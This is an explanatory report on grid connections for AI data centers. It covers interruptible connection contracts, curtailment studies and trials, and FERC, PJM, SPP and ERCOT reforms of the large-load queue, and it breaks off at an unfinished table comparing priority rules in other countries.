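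The largest step came in September. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (2026) lists USD 1.9 billion in federal money for 31 projects, and the recipients will add USD 3.35 billion. They plan to rewire or rebuild more than 1,500 miles of line and install grid-enhancing technologies on nearly 21,000 miles. The department expects this to add over 23 GW of capacity, at about USD 0.23 million per megawatt. The added capacity would be 3–5% of the IEA's worldwide estimate for technology.

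Some of the 23 GW might have been added without the grants. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said many recipients had been considering their projects but had not committed to them, and did not know whether they would have gone ahead otherwise (Levy and Daly (2026), in *Energy Department will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity*). He hoped some improvements would be working before the winter.

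PPL will receive USD 71.5 million to modernize about 30 miles of high-voltage line. Two data centers opened in its territory in 2026, and six more were under construction. Together with those in advanced planning, they could increase PPL's peak demand fivefold by 2032. Voltage uprating offers the largest gain in the IEA's table, but it at most triples what a line can carry, so PPL will probably need new lines as well.

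## How do interruptible connections work, and can data centers use them?

Interruptible, or non-firm, connections account for 750–900 GW of the capacity that the IEA thinks existing grids could free, more than technology does.

For example, a grid node (a substation and the lines that feed it) might be able to carry 500 MW. Existing customers use more than 350 MW for only 200 hours a year, with a peak of 450 MW. A developer wants 150 MW for a data center. The operator can offer a firm connection of only 50 MW, the capacity left at the peak. With a non-firm connection, the data center gets its full 150 MW for 8,560 hours a year and accepts cuts of up to 100 MW in the other 200. If the cuts average 50 MW over those 200 hours, it loses 10,000 MWh a year, or 0.76% of the 1,314,000 MWh it would use at full load all year.

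In the peak hour, the data center has to do without two-thirds of its grid power, a deeper cut than the annual percentage shows.

### Fixed limits, changing limits and who loses power first

The IEA sorts non-firm agreements by whether the limit is fixed in advance or changes with grid conditions, and by how well the user can foresee the cuts. For the 150 MW data center, the four main types could look like this:

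| Type of agreement | Limit on grid power |
|---|---|
| Capacity-limited | 50 MW at all times |
| Time-limited | 50 MW from 4 to 8 p.m. on summer weekdays, 150 MW otherwise |
| Dynamic operating envelope | A limit for each hour, which the operator announces the day before |
| Fully flexible | 150 MW until the operator orders a cut, possibly without warning |

A single fixed limit works well for a solar farm, which reaches full output in only a few hours of the year, but poorly for a data center. Butt, Fatima and Li (2026), in *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, modeled how far a site with 100 MW of computing equipment could lower such a limit by adding solar panels and batteries. Spending USD 100 million lowered it by only about 6% when demand was nearly flat, and by 13.3% when demand followed a daily cycle. Batteries can shift consumption from busy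 hours to quiet ones, which a flat load doesn't have. A limit that applies only when the grid is full is much less restrictive for such a customer.

During congestion, the operator normally cuts firm users only after it has cut every suitable non-firm user. Non-firm users typically receive no compensation for being cut. In return, they may get an earlier connection, a lower connection charge or lower grid tariffs.

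If several non-firm users share a bottleneck, the operator also needs a rule for deciding whose power to cut. Under "last in, first out", which National Grid uses in Britain, the newest customer loses power first. Another method aims to spread interruptions equally over the long run, measured in hours or in lost energy. A third starts with the customer who bid the lowest price for power.

Suppose that data centers A, B and C connected in that order, and the operator needs a cut of 60 MW for one hour. A megawatt-hour of computing is worth USD 1,500 to A, USD 3,000 to B and USD 6,000 to C, and all three bid honestly. (The numbers are invented.)

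| Rule | Cut to A (MW) | Cut to B (MW) | Cut to C (MW) | Value of lost computing (USD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last in, first out | 0 | 0 | 60 | 360,000 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 210,000 |
| Lowest bid first | 60 | 0 | 0 | 90,000 |

Bidding wastes the least computing. Last in, first out can waste the most, but it makes A's cuts easier to predict because new customers don't add to them. With equal shares, each new customer can increase the cuts for everyone who connected earlier.

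### How the IEA reached 750–900 GW

The IEA started with public statements by operators, regulators and governments in places that already use non-firm contracts. It accounted for how each power system works and how congested it is, then scaled the results up by region, much as it did for technology.

Few of the figures in Electricity 2026 describe capacity that operators have already released. RTE in France estimates that fixed limits for wind and solar plants unlocked 18 GW in four years. TenneT expects to free 9 GW in the Netherlands, and ESB Networks up to 1 GW in Ireland. In Japan, requests for non-firm connections reached 26 GW by October 2024, but not all of that capacity has necessarily been connected. The four figures add up to 54 GW, and the IEA's worldwide estimate is 14–17 times as large. Unless the IEA had many more figures to draw on, over 90% of its estimate is extrapolation.

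The estimate also covers power plants and batteries. A proportional share for data centers would be about 46–55 GW, a third of the data center capacity in advanced stages of the connection queue. The French result is little help in estimating how much more capacity data centers could get, because it depends on wind and solar plants seldom running at full output.

Data centers can already sign non-firm contracts in many places. Song and colleagues compared nine system operators and found that six had non-firm connections or curtailment agreements for large loads, while the other three were planning or discussing them. Some US operators now offer faster access to customers who accept curtailment.

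### The Dutch 85% contract

In March 2025, TenneT introduced a contract called the time-dependent transmission right. It guarantees the customer's full capacity for 85% of the time, so TenneT can restrict that capacity for up to 1,314 hours a year. TenneT expects to free 9 GW, which is more than 40% of Dutch peak demand. Power Technology reports that 4 GW of it is on the 220- and 380-kilovolt grid and 5.1 GW on the 110- and 150-kilovolt grid.

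According to the IEA, projects totaling more than 70 GW had applied for such contracts by April 2025, nearly eight times the capacity on offer. Holders pay no charge for contracted capacity, which lowers their grid tariff by up to 50%. The discount can reach 65% for those who also respond to a time-of-day tariff.

The 70 GW shows little about whether data centers want interruptible connections. ESS News' *Battery developers race for Dutch grid access* (2025) describes it as the capacity of customers waiting in the Dutch queue, mainly large batteries. A battery can charge when demand on the grid is low, so it gives up little by accepting an interruptible connection. Some of these projects may also be phantom projects.

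Dutch customers who cannot get the 85% contract may be able to get a fully variable one, which guarantees no particular share of the year. The two have the same tariff, so the 85% contract is always more attractive, according to *Voorstel codewijziging volledig variabel transportrecht*, a proposed rule change published by the Dutch regulator, ACM. But operators can in principle offer an unlimited number of variable contracts because these contracts guarantee so little. According to ACM's *Publiekssamenvatting verbeteropdracht TenneT*, grid companies are expected to work from 2026 to 2029 on the rules, data and computer systems needed to extend variable contracts to regional grids.

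### How much flexible load could the US grid serve?

Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a study from Duke University, estimated how much new load existing US power systems could serve if that load accepted occasional cuts. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that account for 95% of the country's peak. For each area they took the highest summer and winter demand on record as the most the system could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted whatever exceeded the limit as a cut:

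$$c = \frac{\sum_t \max(0,\; L_t + N - P_t)}{8{,}760 \times N}$$

Here $L_t$ is existing demand in hour $t$, $N$ is the new load, $P_t$ is the seasonal limit, and $c$ is the share of the new load's yearly energy that it loses. The 0.76% in the example comes from the same formula, with the node's 500 MW limit as $P_t$. For each area, the researchers looked for the value of $N$ that gave a chosen $c$.

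| Energy lost | New load (GW) | Hours with a cut, per year | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 |

At the 0.5% level, cuts remove about a quarter of the new load on average, but more than half in roughly 22 of the 177 hours.

The study examines whether there are enough power plants but leaves out the power lines. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that a new load could overload a nearby line even when total demand stays below the system's peak. They also ignore how quickly power plants can start and change their output. On the other hand, they don't count the reserve plants that every system keeps beyond its expected peak, which makes their figures too low. They call the result a first-order assessment, and it does not show that 98 GW of data centers could connect without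 new lines.

A more detailed study supports the general result but finds that data centers would need much deeper cuts in the worst hours. In *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) used a model of 16 US regions that chooses generation and cuts together for each hour. They found that the country could serve 50 GW of new load while cutting less than 0.1% of that load's energy. But most regions needed a cut of more than 90% in at least one hour, so a data center would have to disconnect or supply nearly all of its own power. Announced data center sites also did not match the places with spare capacity, and running existing power plants harder raised emissions and wholesale prices.

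Customers that connect early get the best terms. If a second 150 MW data center joined the node in the example and ranked behind the first, it would face cuts whenever existing customers used more than 200 MW. Average demand in the 22 areas is 53% of the peak. At that ratio, the existing customers at the node would use about 240 MW on average, so the second data center would probably face cuts in most hours of the year.

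### What happens at a single connection point

Fatima and Li (2026), in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity*, did include local limits. They simulated a 116-node distribution grid over one day to find the largest data center it could serve at a given node. The data center operator could delay 5% of the computing by up to three hours and use part of the backup battery. The utility could lower the voltage slightly and switch parts of the network to a different substation.

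At a node limited by low voltage, the capacity for computing equipment rose by roughly 50%, from about 10.5 MW to 15.3–16.0 MW. Almost all of the gain came from the switches, which moved the node to a substation with spare capacity. The data center's own flexibility, used alone, added only 2–5%. At two other nodes, all the measures together added about 2% and 4%, because those nodes already had plenty of capacity or the switches did not help.

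These results apply to one synthetic grid and to a data center that can delay very little work, but they still show why a national estimate is not enough to decide a particular connection request. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) likewise argues that the value of a data center's flexibility depends on the grid it connects to, and criticizes headroom estimates that leave out transmission limits.

The practical approach is to test the flexible version of each project in its own connection study. Engineers would model many hours of the year, rather than only the peak hour, and record how often and how deeply the data center would have to cut its power use. This takes more work than a conventional study, but it gives the developer an estimate of the cuts for the actual site.

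### Can a data center cut its demand that far?

A data center can slow its chips, pause jobs, send work to another site, or keep computing on power from batteries and generators. Slowing chips often cuts power by a larger percentage than it cuts computing speed. Mishra, Omidi and Almassalkhi (2026), in *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections*, assume that a job on half its usual power keeps between 57% and 81% of its speed. Jobs that spend much of their time waiting for data from memory slow down the least.

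*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 test of the first two methods in a commercial data center in Phoenix, Arizona. The researchers used 256 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and sorted jobs by how much delay their users could accept. Some jobs had to run at full speed, and others could lose 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. On two days of high demand, software slowed or paused the flexible jobs and reduced the cluster's power by 25% for three hours. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its slowdown limit.

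*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, harder trial in London, which ran 96 newer GPUs for five days. The control software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish. National Grid and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, sent 22 requests, some without warning. The requests contained more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met all of them. In one test it cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds, and in others it held cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours.

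The trials show that the software works, but they are weaker evidence of how much a typical data center can cut its power use. Each cluster used only about 100–130 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of the 150 MW site in the example. Many of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which develops the software. In Phoenix, the researchers and industry partners chose the mix of jobs, and 56–100% of the machines ran work that could be slowed down.

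Data from ordinary operation suggest a much smaller share. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) cites records from 155,410 GPUs, in which interruptible work averaged about 6% of the facility's power. Butt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a million tasks at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, that found a share above 20%. For the 150 MW data center, these shares equal about 9 to 30 MW. If its cuts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 MW, delaying jobs would cover between a sixth and a half of the 10,000 MWh. In the worst hour, the data center would need another 70 to 91 MW from other sources.

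Colangelo and colleagues write that reducing power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW of data centers. That matches the average cut in the Duke study, but the deepest cuts in that study were larger. A site that could reduce its power no further than it did in Phoenix would break its contract when the grid was most strained.

Delayed work also needs idle machines to run on later. A data center that trains AI models around the clock has few, which probably explains why training gained the least from the data center's own flexibility in the simulation by Fatima and Li. In the model by Mishra and colleagues, jobs used up an hour of permitted delay in 2.4–5.3 hours of cuts and took 5.1–14.4 hours to recover it. There may therefore be little work left to delay if a second cut comes on the same day.

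### Customers who need constant service

A company that answers users' questions with AI cannot delay its answers until after the evening peak. In the 100 MW data center that Mishra and colleagues modeled, such work and other fixed demand averaged 52 MW, while jobs that could wait averaged 14 MW.

A data center can reduce its power use by sending some user requests to another site. During a winter peak in Virginia, Williams and colleagues moved 10% of the live traffic on one cluster to another in Illinois. This works if the second site has free chips and its grid is not under stress at the same time. It is more practical for a large cloud company than for a developer with one building.

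An interruptible connection contract limits only the power a data center draws from the grid, so a site with a generator or battery can run its servers at full speed through a cut. Many data centers already own backup generators, although pollution rules may restrict diesel engines to emergencies. Backup batteries also have to keep enough energy for a real power failure. A developer who expects deep cuts may therefore need cleaner generators or a larger battery, which is a smaller step than powering the site permanently without the grid.

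### Is an idle chip too expensive?

Computing is worth far more than the electricity it uses. Mishra and colleagues calculate that renting out a common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, earns USD 4,300–7,100 per megawatt-hour, compared with an industrial electricity price of about USD 85, so even free electricity would not persuade the owner to switch the chip off. For a data center that already has a firm connection, this is a convincing argument against accepting interruptions.

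A data center that is still waiting for grid capacity has idle chips anyway. Without the non-firm part of its connection, the data center in the example would be 100 MW short. It would lose 73,000 MWh of computing in one month, as much as it would lose to seven years of cuts. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) prices this waiting at USD 2.40 per GPU-hour, a market rental price. The cost is lower for a company that can install the chips at another site in the meantime, or that has not yet bought them.

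On-site power also makes the cuts cheaper. In the case study by Mishra and colleagues, the grid limits cost the data center USD 6.3 million a year in lost work and penalties for late jobs, even when software chose the least valuable work to slow. Adding a 5 MW generator and a 2.5 MW battery reduced that cost by about 90%. This figure accounts for the cost of running the equipment but not of buying it, and it depends on job values the researchers assumed. Still, the generator's power costs USD 100 per megawatt-hour, far less than the value of the lost work, so the savings could pay for a good deal of equipment.

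### How many hours will the operator cut?

The 200 hours in the example are a forecast, and a hot summer, a failed line or a new factory nearby could raise the number. Lenders may hesitate to finance a data center whose income depends on how often its power is interrupted. Norris and colleagues report averages over nine years, so some years were above those figures.

A contractual cap, like the one in the Dutch 85% contract, limits the risk, but it may be far above the expected number of hours. If the operator cut the data center by 100 MW in all 1,314 permitted hours, the loss would be 131,400 MWh, or 10% of a year's full-load use instead of 0.76%. A lender who plans for the worst case would have to assume the 10% loss. A lower cap would help the developer, but the operator could then offer less capacity, since it has to be sure of staying within the cap even in a bad year.

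Advance notice also helps, because a data center operator with a day's warning can run urgent jobs early and charge its batteries. Operators can't prepare this way when a line fails without warning, but the London trial suggests that software can make part of the cut in under a minute.

### Temporary limits that become permanent

A developer that signs a non-firm contract to connect during a five-year wait for a new transformer may find that the operator never installs it. The operator has less reason to hurry once the customer is connected, especially if it pays nothing for cutting the customer's power. According to the IEA, EU Directive 2024/1711 explicitly allows flexible connections as a temporary measure until the operator reinforces the grid, or as a permanent one where reinforcement is not efficient. By November 2025, 15 member states had introduced such connections.

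A permanent limit can be cheaper than a grid upgrade. Suppose a USD 31 million transformer would end the cuts in the example. With a 7% return and a 40-year write-off, it would cost about USD 2.9 million in its first year, or USD 295 for each megawatt-hour it saves from being cut. If the data center already owns a generator that it can run for USD 100 per megawatt-hour, keeping the limit costs less. If it has to stop computing worth thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour, the transformer costs far less. A grid operator that pays no compensation bears neither the generator cost nor the loss of computing, so it may make the wrong choice.

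The developer can protect itself with a contract that sets a date after which the operator must provide firm service or compensate it for further interruptions. Operators may resist this because permits and transformer deliveries are largely outside their control.

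## How is the United States changing the queue for data centers?

An American data center's location still mostly determines whether it can get a non-firm connection, or even a study with a deadline. In June 2026, FERC told six regional grid operators to defend their rules for large loads or change them, and five of them filed new rules that November. Texas, whose main grid lies largely outside FERC's authority, approved its own rules on the same day as FERC's June orders.

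### Who has authority over a connection?

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, while states regulate retail sales, power plants and distribution grids. A data center involves both levels because it usually buys its power at retail from a utility, and that power arrives over transmission lines that FERC regulates.

For example, the developer of a data center in Ohio sends its request to the local utility, which studies the physical connection. PJM Interconnection, which runs the transmission grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., studies the effect on the wider grid. Ohio's regulator approves the terms on which the utility sells the power, and state and local authorities decide whether the developer may build on the site. FERC approves PJM's tariff, the document that sets the prices and conditions for using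 the transmission grid.

FERC historically did not claim authority over connecting loads, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *FERC Large Load Interconnection Preliminary Rulemaking*. In October 2025, the Energy Department argued that FERC should claim this authority. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called this a proposal to federalize load connections.

FERC eventually claimed only part of that authority. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, FERC asserts exclusive authority over how operators and utilities study transmission service for large loads. It reasons that the study determines which upgrades the grid needs, and transmission customers pay for those upgrades through rates that FERC regulates. States keep control over retail terms, who may sell power to a data center, and where developers build.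 FERC left other questions about its authority open.

Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators* is only partly right in reporting that the commissioners declined to assert federal jurisdiction over reforming the process, because the study within that process largely determines how long a developer waits and what the utility has to build.

### From the Energy Department's proposal to FERC's orders

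Energy Secretary Chris Wright started the federal process on October 23, 2025, by sending FERC an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which seeks public comment on ideas before a rule is drafted. Among the main ideas listed on FERC's page for the case, *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, are that loads above 20 MW that agree to curtailment might get their studies within 60 days, and that large loads might pay the full cost of the upgrades they need. Wright wanted a final decision by April 30, 2026, but FERC was free to choose other solutions, as the law firm Orrick explains in *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025).

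The proposal responded to long waits. Developers in some regions wait as long as seven years, according to *Large Load Reform*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, told FERC in *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026) that some AI data centers face years of delay even where power is available.

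In April, FERC announced that it would act by June. On June 18, its five commissioners voted unanimously to issue "show cause" orders to PJM, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the Midwest operator MISO, and the operators of California, New York and New England. In such an order, FERC states that an operator's tariff appears unjust and unreasonable, and the operator must either defend the tariff or explain how to fix it. The operator can also propose its own changes, which FERC strongly encouraged.

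The orders give the operators 60 days to respond and 30 days to report on whether they will have enough generation for large loads, according to FERC's summary, *From Bottlenecks to Breakthrough* (2026). Heidari reports that five operators asked FERC to suspend the 60-day deadline and that FERC agreed to pauses of up to 90 days. New England's operator received its pause on August 14 and filed its new rules on November 13 (ISO New England, *Large Loads Integration Key Project*).

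For power plants, FERC wrote standard text in Order No. 2023 and required operators to add it to their tariffs. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) contrasts this with the June orders, which go to each operator separately. An operator can therefore build on its existing rules, but a developer comparing sites in several regions may face six different sets of rules.

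Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to address its concerns, as Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

### What FERC wants the new rules to contain

In the order to PJM, FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 MW that connects at more than 69 kilovolts. Data centers that share a connection point with a power plant fall under a separate case. For the others, FERC asked PJM to justify the absence of several features from its tariff:

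- **Rolling applications.** A utility could apply on behalf of a data center at any time of the year.
- **Entry conditions.** Applicants would pay a non-refundable fee and make growing commitments as the study proceeds. They would also disclose any similar request for the same customer.
- **A study deadline.** The utility would receive the results, with estimated costs and construction times, within 60–90 days.
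- **Credit for flexibility.** The study would take into account that a data center is willing to limit its power use, which may make some upgrades unnecessary.
- **Alternatives to new lines.** Engineers would always consider dynamic line ratings, advanced conductors and similar technology. If they chose a conventional upgrade, they would have to explain why.

These findings are preliminary, so PJM could still persuade FERC that some of the features are unnecessary. FERC also wants new rules to leave existing contracts unchanged and allow time to finish agreements that are nearly complete, so developers who have already negotiated a connection would not have to start again.

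FERC also asked why PJM's tariff does not require large loads to send live data, limit sudden changes in demand and let the operator disconnect them remotely in an emergency. A month later, on July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers switched to their own generators after a routine grid disturbance, the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), an article on PJM's news site, Inside Lines, describes a November 16 filing that would require data centers to stay connected during such disturbances.

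### PJM: one review for power plants and data centers

PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that. It has no connection queue for loads, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Each utility studies requests under its own procedures and tells PJM once a year how much new large load to expect. In September 2026, 12 utilities presented their figures, and PJM began checking how likely the projects were to go ahead. When a utility plans a local upgrade for a data center, PJM tests only whether the upgrade would harm the wider grid.

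Power plants go through a separate PJM process with an application period, three rounds of studies and a final negotiation. Developers decide after each round whether to continue. The first full cycle under the reformed rules drew 715 projects totaling 201.5 GW, according to Power Magazine. Applications closed in April 2026, and PJM (2025) expected to finish the cycle in April 2028.

Five grid operators have made new proposals for connecting large loads, according to Patel (2026) in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. In November 2026, PJM proposed to study power plants and large loads together in a single one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. The other operators' filings focused on flexible loads, data centers that bring their own generation, and cost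 transparency. FERC usually has about 60 days to act on such filings, so they were still proposals in early December.

Reviewing a new power plant and a new data center together can avoid grid upgrades that separate studies would require. Suppose the lines into an area can carry another 300 MW in either direction. Studied separately, a 500 MW plant would export 200 MW too much, and a 450 MW data center would import 150 MW too much. If engineers study them together, they find that the plant supplies the data center and only 50 MW leaves the area, so the existing lines are enough.

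That result holds only while both are running. If the plant shuts down, the data center has to cut its grid demand by 150 MW. If the data center shuts down, the plant has to cut its output by 200 MW. The utility can avoid both upgrades if both owners accept these cuts, which is why combined studies work best with non-firm connections.

### Would a combined queue slow both sides?

John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy electricity, thinks PJM's plan would delay new power plants as well as new customers. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026), he calls the plan a "mega queue" that would bring chaos to the region.

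The concern seems justified for data centers, because a year is four to six times as long as the 60–90 days that FERC considers reasonable for a large-load study. If PJM accepted applications only once a year, a developer who had just missed the deadline would wait nearly a year for the review to start and another year for the result. FERC suggested rolling applications, which would avoid the extra wait, but they are hard to combine with a group study that needs a fixed list of projects.

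A combined review also means that a withdrawal on one side can affect the other. In the example above, the data center needs a new study if the power plant drops out. A simulation by Heidari suggests that withdrawals could spread widely when many projects share costs. When each project shared costs with 3 to 10 others, one round of withdrawals caused few further ones. With 20 others, an initial loss of 10% of the projects led almost all of them to leave. This did not happen when the remaining projects shared the departing ones' costs in proportion, so the risk depends on how PJM would divide the costs. The model is highly simplified and covers only power plants and storage.

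The argument for PJM's position is that a quick connection study is of little use if there is no power for the data center. PJM's capacity auction for 2028/2029, which pays power plants to be available, left a shortfall of about 6.8 GW. A one-year deadline would also be half the length of the current cycle for power plants. If PJM met it, data centers waiting for generation could benefit even though their own studies took longer.

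Meeting it would be difficult because PJM would have to study two kinds of applicants in half the time it now allows for one, and it has never run a queue for loads. In its comments on the Energy Department's proposal, PJM (2025) raised doubts similar to Miller's, questioning whether a load queue would lead to better results and whether the benefits would outweigh the difficulty of running one.

### PJM's rejected plan for emergencies

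PJM had also tried to let data centers connect before enough power plants were available. Its market monitor, an independent watchdog, objected in November 2025 that PJM would be adding loads it could not serve reliably. The monitor wanted data centers to wait until PJM had enough transmission and generation for them (PA Environment Daily's *PJM Market Monitor Files Complaint With FERC* (2025)).

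PJM chose to connect new large loads and manage the shortage. As the American Public Power Association describes the plan, utilities would have had to bring new generating capacity at least equal to the peak demand of these loads. In an emergency, PJM would have told areas without enough new capacity to reduce demand in proportion to their shortfall. If one area had a shortfall of 1,500 MW and another had 500 MW, they would have shared an 800 MW cut as 600 MW and 200 MW. PJM would have ordered these cuts before calling on customers it pays to reduce demand.

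FERC rejected most of PJM's plan in October 2026, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The dispute over authority matters to developers because FERC can tell a grid operator how to study a data center, but the states may have authority over a regional rule about which retail customers lose power first.

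### Southwest Power Pool: 90-day studies and a temporary connection

SPP, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, already had new rules when FERC issued the June orders, and FERC praised SPP's rules as innovative. The rules cover loads of at least 50 MW, or at least 10 MW if the connection is at 69 kilovolts or less.

The utility applies on the data center's behalf with a non-refundable USD 10,000 fee and a USD 100,000 deposit for the main study. SPP requires another USD 200,000 if the project needs a detailed simulation of electrical waveforms, and the owner of the local lines may ask for USD 25,000 for its own study. The process has a 90-day timeline.

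The maximum for a 200 MW data center is USD 335,000, or about USD 1,700 per megawatt. A company that filed the same project in three places would pay about USD 1 million, mostly in deposits toward the studies. FERC expects the deposits to discourage speculative requests. They are small compared with the cost of a data center, but Amprion's EUR 50,000 fee in Germany suggests even a modest payment can remove many weak projects.

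If the grid cannot provide firm service right away, the developer has two faster options. One is to pair the data center with a new power plant no more than two substations away. SPP studies such plants one at a time, outside the ordinary queue, and lets them supply power only to serve that load.

This restriction partly protects other power plants in the queue, because the new plant cannot use the grid to sell to distant customers. The new plant could still use up local capacity that another developer was counting on, such as room under the short-circuit limits of nearby breakers.

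The other option is a non-firm service that SPP provides only when the grid has room, for at most seven years. The time limit is meant to make customers secure generation and complete the upgrades they need for firm service, which reduces the risk that temporary limits on service become permanent. But customers do not control how quickly a utility builds, and an extra-high-voltage line takes about eight years on average in the United States. A data center that needs one could reach the seven-year limit before the line is ready.

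FERC approved the study process and the power plant option in January 2026 and the non-firm service on June 5. It is too early to tell whether data centers will open sooner, because building one usually takes longer than these rules have existed.

### Texas: sorting the requests before studying them

Texas regulators approved the rules for ERCOT's first group study, Batch Zero, on June 18, 2026, as Walton reported. ERCOT begins by sorting the projects, each of which needs an approved study and computer model. ERCOT also proposed that developers disclose similar requests, which would help it find a project that has applied in several places. FERC cited this proposal as a precedent for the disclosure it suggested to PJM.

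ERCOT then studies the eligible projects as a group, and projects that do not qualify have to wait for a later group. Applying early still helped somewhat, because it gave developers more time to obtain the approved study.

Less than half of the requested capacity qualified in the preliminary results. The qualifying projects may not all be real, because a speculative developer can also pay for a study and a model.

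Governor Greg Abbott's audit is meant to test developers' claims more directly. A company with a site but no money or customers would find it harder to explain its financing than to meet a technical requirement. But serious developers are also waiting longer while the state looks for phantom projects. The information available so far about Batch Zero covers the sorting of projects but not how much power the eligible ones will get.

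In October 2026, the Energy Department urged PJM to continuously track each project after it enters the process, checking whether it starts up, shrinks, falls behind or is cancelled (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). An audit at the start cannot show that a developer will lose its financing a year later.

### Are the queues for power plants moving faster?

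Data centers also depend on the queue for power plants, which FERC began to reform three years earlier. Order No. 2023 requires developers to control their site and put down larger deposits, and it sets a fixed calendar. Developers have 45 days to apply, grid operators then spend 60 days discussing the requests with them, and a 150-day cluster study follows. Grid operators that miss a study deadline face penalties.

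By June 2026, the industry group Advanced Energy United saw significant progress in carrying out such reforms but no evidence yet that operators were processing requests faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*). Power plants that opened in 2024 and 2025 had taken a median of 5.2 years from request to operation, compared with less than two years for those that opened between 2000 and 2007. Most of the recent plants applied under the old rules, so the 5.2-year median is not evidence of whether the reform works.

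On November 20, 2026, FERC approved a plan by MISO to speed up studies of about 125 GW of power plants and storage left over from earlier application rounds. MISO expected further delays without the plan (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). States and renewable energy developers supported it. The Organization of MISO States thought the plan could considerably speed up the old rounds while leaving MISO responsible for reliability (Howland (2026), in *States, renewable developers back MISO’s accelerated interconnection queue plan*).

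Faster studies will not help every project. In December 2025, PJM had about 42.5 GW of power plant projects with signed connection agreements. Any of these not yet built are waiting for something other than the queue, such as financing, permits or equipment.

### Do priority lanes shorten waits or move them?

Several grid operators now let certain projects skip the ordinary queue. PJM (2026) lists four such routes for power plants. The newest, which FERC accepted in June 2026, handles up to 10 requests a year for large new plants or expansions. It runs in parallel with the ordinary cycle, according to Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026). SPP offers data centers faster access if they bring a power plant or accept cuts in their power supply.

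If the same engineers do all the studies, a priority lane moves most of the wait to other applicants. Suppose a queue has ten projects, each study takes one month, and project J is last. Four of the other nine are phantom projects, spread evenly through the queue.

| | J's wait (months) | Average wait of the five other real projects (months) |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 10 | 5 |
| J moves to the front | 1 | 6 |
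| The operator removes the four phantom projects | 6 | 3 |

Moving J to the front saves it nine months but delays each of the other nine projects by a month, so the total wait is the same. That could still be worthwhile if J is a power plant that the region urgently needs. Entry conditions are the better first step because they remove phantom projects, which shortens the wait for every serious project. An operator can also add engineers for the priority lane, so that the other projects need not be delayed.

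A project that skips ahead may also take spare grid capacity. In the earlier substation example, applicant A needed no upgrade because its 60 MW fitted into the 80 MW available. If applicant D had gone first and taken 50 MW, only 30 MW would have been left, and A would have had to pay USD 31 million for a transformer and wait for it to be built. If D had accepted cuts to its supply at the peak, it would have used none of the firm capacity, and A would still have needed no upgrade.

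SPP's non-firm service therefore leaves more grid capacity for other applicants than giving priority to firm connections would. The effect of a data center that brings its own power plant is between the two, because it adds supply but may still use local grid capacity.

According to Heidari, MISO went back to studying power plants in its priority lane one at a time, so that one withdrawal would not force it to restudy a whole group. SPP also individually studies plants that serve a large load. Both operators use the older method for their most urgent projects, while FERC requires group studies for the rest. The older method is quick when few projects qualify, but it would probably become slow again if hundreds did.

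Even a perfect study process would remove only part of the wait. For a load that needs a line extension from American Transmission Company in Wisconsin, cutting planning and studies to three months would shorten the whole process from 24 to 21 months in the fastest case, and from 78 to 63 in the slowest. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), which campaigns for more transmission, similarly told FERC that the Energy Department's proposal left out the grid capacity needed to deliver the power. Faster studies would help a data center that needs no new line much more, because the study may be the longest part of its wait.

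## How do other countries decide which data centers connect first?

American regulators mostly consider whether a developer is serious and whether it will accept cuts in its power supply. Several other governments also decide which kinds of project should get priority for scarce capacity, and the choice of rule can change which project connects first. Suppose a substation has room for 100 MW and five projects each need all of it. They applied in this order: a speculative data center with no land or permit, an ordinary data center, an AI data center in a zone the government has selected, a steelworks planning to replace its coal furnaces with electric ones, and a housing district with a hospital. All except the speculative data center are ready to build.

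| Rule | Where | Who gets the 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
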